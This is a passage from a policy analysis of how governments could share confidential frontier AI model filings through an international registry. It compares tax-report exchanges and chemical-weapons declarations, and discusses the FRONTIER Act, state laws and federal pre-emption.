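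By 11 October the administration had reversed its position, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change. When Bloomberg asked whether it would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", NDTV Profit reported. He added that he was very confident the institute would be able to test the latest models.

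Britain could not have forced the companies to cooperate, because the institute has no legal power to compel access and would need legislation to get it, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. They count 17 days between the report of the request and the restoration of access. The interruption was short, but it affected one of America's closest allies, and a request was apparently enough to cause it.

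### Model access and filings are different things

Both disputes concerned the use of models. A British tester with early access to a model can have it search for software flaws, and so can anyone who steals the tester's password. Nobody can use a record of the model's name, training compute and contact address to attack a computer, so a government that refuses to share a model may still agree to share a record of it.

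Officials would find it even easier to withhold a filing than to stop a company from giving a foreign institute access. A company can give that access directly unless its government intervenes, but an agency that holds the only copy of a confidential filing outside the company can block an exchange by doing nothing.

Export controls might also affect some filings. If a developer's technical documentation explained how it had trained a model to break into computers, BIS might treat the explanation as controlled technology and require a licence to send it to Brussels. BIS would have a much weaker case for controlling a figure for total compute. Neither the June order nor the September request, as publicly described, mentioned the notifications that developers owe the European Commission.

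### Country-by-country tax reports

Tax authorities already exchange confidential company filings on a large scale. Under rules that the OECD and the G20 agreed in 2015, a multinational group with annual revenue of at least €750 million reports its revenue, profit, tax and number of employees for each country where it operates. It normally files one report, in its home country, whose government passes it on to other governments.

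Suppose a Japanese group with subsidiaries in Canada and Germany ends its financial year on 31 December 2025.

1. It files its report with the Japanese tax authority by 31 December 2026.
2. The authority converts the report into a common electronic format, if the company has not already done so.
3. It sends the report through an encrypted system to the Canadian and German authorities by 31 March 2027.
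4. They use it to decide which transactions deserve a closer look, but may not calculate the group's tax from the report alone.

The exchange needed several layers of law. A multilateral tax convention already allowed governments to exchange information automatically and required recipients to keep it secret. Tax authorities then signed a more specific agreement on these reports, and each country passed its own filing rules. The United States uses bilateral arrangements instead of the multilateral agreement. Its tax-secrecy statute expressly allows disclosures to treaty partners, but the Defense Production Act has no such exception.

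Governments can also require a group's local subsidiary to file directly if the group's home country does not exchange reports. The EU AI Act already has a similar effect, since a foreign developer that sells a systemic-risk model in Europe must notify the Commission whatever its own government requires.

The comparison with tax reports also fails because each report goes only to countries where the group operates, and the OECD does not keep a central collection. An AI registry would need one, or at least a way to search the national lists together. The tax timetable is far too slow for AI. In the example, Germany receives the report up to 15 months after the financial year ends, and a frontier model may be obsolete by then.

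Reciprocity would also be harder for AI. Many countries are home to large multinationals, so most tax authorities both send and receive useful reports. The leading AI developers are concentrated in the United States and China, so those two governments would supply most of the records from home-country filings and receive few in return, except from each other.

### Declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention

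The Chemical Weapons Convention is closer to what a registry needs because governments send their declarations to a central secretariat. The convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states. The secretariat, part of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), receives confidential information about private factories and can inspect them.

Phosgene, for example, is used to make plastics, but armies used it as a poison gas in the First World War. An American plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of it in a year must declare this to BIS, which also surveyed AI developers in 2024. The US government sends the OPCW a national declaration within 90 days of the end of the year. At least 60 days before a year begins, it also declares what such plants expect to make. A registry would similarly need both forecasts and later reports for training runs.

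The convention's Confidentiality Annex sets rules for handling declared information. The government that supplies the information can mark it as confidential, and the OPCW uses three levels of protection. Staff may see only what their work requires and must sign secrecy agreements. Other member states can receive the declarations to judge whether everyone is complying, but they must protect the confidential parts. A special commission handles disputes over alleged breaches of confidentiality.

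The declaration also limits how much a company reveals. For chemicals such as phosgene, a plant reports its output as a broad range, like 30 to 200 tonnes or 200 to 1,000 tonnes. Inspectors learn roughly how large the plant is, but competitors would learn little about its exact production even if the declaration leaked.

This arrangement required a treaty that took governments more than ten years to negotiate, followed by national legislation. Congress passed the US implementing law in 1998. The law protects companies' confidential information from public-records requests but expressly allows the government to give it to the OPCW. BIS already helps supply an international secretariat with confidential company information, under a statute written for that purpose.

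The OPCW's members have agreed to ban chemical weapons, and their declarations help them check that civilian factories are not breaking the ban. Governments have no comparable agreement about which frontier models, if any, a company must not build. Without one, they may find it harder to explain why a rival government should see their companies' filings. An OPCW inspector can also compare a declaration with a plant's tanks, pipes and production records, whereas officials have no routine technical means of checking the compute total a company reports.

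### Asking developers for consent

The quickest way around the limits would be for a developer to send the secretariat a copy of its domestic filings. No official would disclose anything, so the US confidentiality statutes and California's list of recipients would not block the transfer.

Alternatively, the developer could sign a waiver that lets the authority share its file. Competition authorities often ask for such waivers when several are reviewing the same merger. Companies tend to agree because coordinated reviews can save time and avoid conflicting decisions. AI developers would have more reason to sign if participating governments accepted one filing in place of several.

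A waiver would work better in some places than in others. In the EU, it would remove much of the trade-secret objection. Under the Defense Production Act, a company could withdraw its request for confidential treatment, but the president could still deem the information confidential. In California, consent would not add a secretariat to the statutory list of permitted recipients, so the developer would do better to send its own copy. In China, the government might also have to agree.

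Requiring consent also makes the registry depend on the companies it is meant to track. A developer with an embarrassing test result could refuse, and a willing developer might stop consenting if its government objected. In September, a White House request put early testing in Britain at risk.

### Sending a shorter record

Officials could leave out trade secrets. For a model already on sale, the developer's name, the model's name, the release date and a public contact are rarely confidential. Compute could be reported in ranges, as phosgene production is. With bands of 1 to 3 × 10^25, 3 to 10 × 10^25 and above 10^26 FLOP, a Californian official could see which models were close to the state's threshold without learning any exact total. The location field could name a country instead of a data centre.

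This would probably satisfy Article 78 in many cases, because the Commission would no longer send the most sensitive business information. It might even publish the result as the list that Article 52 already requires.

It would help less with the Defense Production Act, whose confidentiality clause covers more than trade secrets. If a company asked BIS to keep its whole answer confidential, the clause would protect all of it, including the company's name. BIS could ask companies to mark only the sensitive parts, but they would have more reason to mark too much than too little.

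Unreleased models are the hardest case because their existence may be secret, so removing the compute total and test results would not make a record safe to share. A registry limited to short, non-confidential records would therefore list mostly released models. Removing too much information would also make a record useless, as with the anonymous totals in California's annual incident report.

### Making exchange a treaty duty

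A treaty could solve the legal problem most completely. In the United States, a treaty with an implementing statute would provide the authority the Trade Secrets Act requires and would override California's list. An EU agreement with other countries would bind the Commission and could name the secretariat as a recipient. China could approve transfers through its ratification process. The treaty could also set security standards for the secretariat and penalties for leaks that cover all companies' filings, which individual company waivers could not do.

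Governments would still want exceptions. If a treaty let each state withhold any information whose disclosure it considered a threat to national security, the United States could withhold the results of its classified cyber tests, and China could withhold almost anything it had designated as secret. If the exceptions were too narrow, both countries might refuse to join. One compromise would require a short record for every model and allow exceptions only for test results and technical details.

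The United States looks unlikely to take part soon. Treaties need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, and Business Standard reports that Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme" in September.

The EU already requires notifications about American models sold in Europe, so it could start a registry by agreement with Japan, Canada and other willing governments, and cover those models even if the US government shared nothing. But the registry would omit models kept off the European market, and the US government might try to restrict what American developers send to the EU.

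## How repeal, amendment and pre-emption affect a registry

A government that lets its officials share filings can later repeal or amend the duty to file them. A registry might then lack entries for new models or hold records that nobody updates any more. If an amendment changes the definition of a covered model, filings might continue to arrive but for different models.

### What it takes to end each scheme

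The table starts with the schemes that are easiest to end.

| Scheme | What it takes to end it | What a registry would be left with |
|---|---|---|
| BIS proposal of 2024 | BIS leaves the rule unfinished | A gap, since no company ever had to file a quarterly notice |
| OECD reporting | A company stops filing | A frozen report from that company |
| Federal framework of June 2026 | The president revokes the order | Frozen records of any models the NSA had named |
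| China's filing rules | The departments that issued them withdraw them | Frozen public lists |
| Laws in California, New York and Illinois | The state's legislature repeals the law, or Congress pre-empts it | Frozen records, or new federal definitions |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | The national legislature repeals it | Frozen records; a changed definition if the government only amends the decree |
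| EU AI Act | The Commission proposes repeal, and the Parliament and member states agree | Frozen records; a changed definition after an amendment, which is likelier |

Frozen records are probably the most misleading, because they look current. If BIS had sent its survey answers to a registry in 2024, an official might still find an entry for a planned training run but could not tell whether the company had finished the run, cancelled it or started a bigger one.

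The ranking reflects how many people must agree to a change, not how long a rule will last. China's "interim" measures have lasted more than three years. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, before the Act took effect (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). New York rewrote the RAISE Act three months after the governor signed it. A new duty seems most vulnerable to change before its start date, so a registry should not rely on it until the first filings arrive.

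### Powers to move a threshold

A threshold can change while the law that contains it stays in force. The European Commission can amend the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a regulation that the AI Act empowers it to adopt. Under Article 51, it must do this when the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art, for example because algorithms or hardware have improved. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. If neither objects, the new threshold takes effect without a vote.

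Biden's order gave the US Commerce Secretary more freedom to set and update the technical conditions for reporting. Commerce never adopted its own conditions, so the interim threshold of 10^26 operations applied until the order was revoked.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must advise the Legislature on whether to update definitions such as "frontier model", but it cannot change them itself. If it recommended a threshold of 10^25 in January 2027, the change would still need a bill and would probably not apply before 2028.

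The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise its 10^26 threshold, but only Congress could lower it. This is odd, because the Under Secretary would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower a threshold.

### When one member moves its threshold

Suppose a registry lists models above 10^25 FLOP, and the EU raises its threshold to 10^26 in 2028. The EU's rules would no longer cover a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and sold in Europe, though people would still be using it.

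If the registry copied the EU's new threshold and deleted the entry, officials elsewhere would lose a useful record. Under the projection for the end of 2028, the list could shrink from 165 models to 81 even if no developer withdrew one. It would be better to keep the entry and mark the date when the legal duty to update it ended. The registry could also publish separate counts of models above 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, so readers could follow either series across the change.

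But no marking system would supply records of new models that fall between the two thresholds. The registry would have to ask developers to file them voluntarily, or persuade another member to require them.

If a government lowered its training-compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations and required records of older models, the registry might receive dozens of entries in one month. It would need to show when each model was trained, or officials might mistake the new entries for a surge in training.

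Advance notice would help in both cases. Under the FRONTIER Act, a higher threshold could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication and would not cancel duties that had already arisen. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold to 10^27 on 1 March 2029, the change could apply from 28 August. A developer that learned on 20 August that it had lost control of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations would still have to report the loss, but one that learned this on 5 September would not.

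### Executive attempts to displace state laws

Congress can pre-empt state laws by statute but has so far refused to do this for AI in general. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

President Trump then tried executive action, signing Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on 11 December 2025. The order directed the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws that conflict with national AI policy and withhold some federal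 broadband money from those states.

None of this cancels a state law. The task force has to persuade a court that the law is unconstitutional or that existing federal law displaces it, and the funding condition only gives a state a reason to repeal its own law.

The Justice Department and xAI both sued over Colorado's AI Act, but Colorado replaced the law before a court ruled. In October 2026 the department folded the litigation task force into a broader Super Intelligence Task Force, which also coordinates criminal cases against people who misuse AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The new task force will coordinate the department's civil lawsuits on AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), so the department could still challenge state laws.

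The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, took a related approach on 1 July 2026, when it voted to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Broadband Breakfast reports that, under the statement, a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". A policy statement explains how an agency reads the law but does not bind the courts. Colorado's original Act concerned discrimination in decisions such as hiring, so even if the FTC's argument succeeded there, it might not apply to a duty to report a frontier-model incident.

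### What the FRONTIER Act would collect

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would create a national reporting system and restrict the states' own systems. The table compares the July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) with the state laws.

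| Point | FRONTIER Act, July text | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Above 10^26 operations | Same |
| Large developer | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
| Loss of control, or theft of weights | Reportable even if nobody is hurt | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
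| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York |
| Recipient | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | An emergency agency and a financial regulator |
| Public list of large developers | Yes, with statements renewed every year | New York only, every two years |

Unlike the states' revenue test, the spending test would cover most laboratories that raise billions from investors before they sell much. The July attack on Hugging Face would probably also have been reportable if the models involved were above the threshold.

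One federal office would be easier for an international registry to deal with than several state agencies. The Under Secretary could add questions to the incident form by regulation, including one about the model's name. Developers would publish safety information about each model in a machine-readable format and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of any report they redacted.

The bill does not require developers to report a training run before it begins, or to give an exact compute total or the data centre's location. The Under Secretary would have to limit access to incident reports and internal-use summaries to staff who need them. State attorneys general could opt in to receive these filings, but the reporting section does not mention foreign governments.

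### Section 9(b) and the proposed floor

Section 9(b) would stop states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. California might argue that SB 53's duties are not "new" because they predate the bill. The summary weakens that argument, but it is not part of the law.

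The timetable could leave a registry without reports from either the states or Commerce for months. If the July text became law on 1 March 2027, section 9(b) would apply at once, but Commerce would have until 28 August to open a channel for incident reports. Large developers would not have to register until March 2028. AVERI, an institute that studies AI auditing, praised the bill but wanted Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready, according to a statement on Capitol Releases.

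On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that would turn section 9(b) into a floor. States could keep laws more protective than the federal one, which would pre-empt weaker laws. Broadband Breakfast noted that the full text was not yet public.

It may be hard to decide which law is more protective. A laboratory with $600 million in revenue last year and $800 million in AI spending over three years would be a large developer under California's law but not under the July federal text. For a laboratory with $60 million in revenue and $3 billion in AI spending over the same periods, the reverse would be true. California's law would therefore be stricter on the first laboratory's safety framework, but it would be weaker on incident deadlines for both laboratories. Unless the final text specifies whether to compare whole laws or individual duties, developers might not know where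 to file.

A federal floor, which states could add to, would preserve more sources for a registry but produce more duplicate reports. A single federal system would reduce this duplication, but the registry would lose most of its American filings if Congress later repealed that system.

### Industry, states and civil-liberties groups

The main industry argument is consistency. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told a Washington panel on 1 December that companies want a standard they can follow in all 50 states. He warned that conflicting rules cost smaller businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

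This argument is stronger for AI law in general than for frontier filings, because few small businesses train models above 10^26 operations and the three state frontier laws largely copy one another. CCIA estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI.

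State legislators from both parties oppose pre-emption. In a June letter, 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent asked Congress to remove it from an earlier draft of the federal plan, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have pre-empted state laws on AI development for three years. Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, who signed the letter, objected at the December panel that "Three years is a lifetime in AI". His objection applies more strongly to the July text of section 9(b), which has no expiry date.

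Fiefia also said that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which are the main subject of section 9(b). But he had proposed a Utah bill requiring developers above 10^26 operations to report safety incidents. The bill failed in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). He seems willing to accept federal rules on these risks, but not to leave them unregulated until Congress acts.

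Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to override state laws. At the panel, he accepted that a federal law could bring consistency, but he wanted Congress to make it match the strongest state protections. States could then enforce their own laws unless they directly conflicted with federal requirements.

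### After the midterm elections

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They add that Trahan may advance her revised bill without Obernolte, who has not endorsed the changes. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, will join the House.

The current bill will lapse when the new Congress begins in January, so Trahan would have to reintroduce it. President Trump could veto a version he disliked, and the Democrats do not have the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain. None of the three panellists on 1 December was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive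 AI law within a year.

A narrower bill, the American AI Security Act, would create a different kind of notification duty. Introduced on 10 November, it would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release, along with information about their training and safety tests, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If it passed, federal officials would receive records that they now get only if companies volunteer them, but the NSA might still be unwilling to share those records abroad.

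### Would an international commitment have protected the US duty?

Biden's order was fragile because one person could revoke it and Commerce had not finished the permanent rule. Since the revocation, California's statute has survived a year of federal opposition, and the Omnibus has left the EU's notification duty unchanged. The loss of the order therefore does not show that national duties in general are too fragile to support a registry.

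On a more hopeful reading, an international commitment would have made revocation harder. Other governments would have complained about missing American records, and the president might have had to give notice before withdrawing.

On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's AI order, ending its notification duty at once. The same day, he ordered the United States to leave the Paris Agreement, which includes climate reporting duties. That withdrawal took effect only on 27 January 2026 because the agreement requires a year's notice.

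But the international commitments did not keep the United States reporting. Under an older climate treaty, which the Senate had approved in 1992, the United States owed the UN an inventory of its greenhouse gas emissions by 15 April 2025, but it missed the deadline. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, obtained the inventory through a public-records request and published it. Nobody could rely on such a request to obtain confidential filings about unreleased AI models.

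An international commitment would therefore have slowed a formal withdrawal, but might not have kept companies filing. A domestic statute would have protected the filings better. A president who wanted to leave the Chemical Weapons Convention would have to give 90 days' notice, and the 1998 law that requires American companies to file declarations would remain in force until Congress repealed it. BIS might stop sending the declarations abroad, but companies would still have to file them.

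### Rules for members that change or leave

A registry could limit the damage with a few rules that members accept when they join:

- The registry keeps its own threshold and counting method, and changes them only after giving notice. Each record also shows which national laws apply.
- Every record shows the date when somebody last confirmed it and the legal duty behind it.
- A departing member gives at least 180 days' notice and sends a final update. The registry keeps the records already received and continues to protect any confidential information in them.
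- Developers agree in advance to file directly if their government's channel closes.

Suppose Congress created a reporting duty, Commerce passed the records to a registry, and Congress later repealed the duty. Commerce would send a last update, and the registry would mark each American entry with the date of that update. A developer that had agreed to file directly with the registry would then submit its own changes. If it sold the model in Europe, the European Commission could check the compute total against the notification it had received, provided it had permission to share the result.

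Direct filing would still depend on the developer's consent. For an unreleased model, the registry would also need its own secure system and a confidentiality promise that its member governments would enforce.
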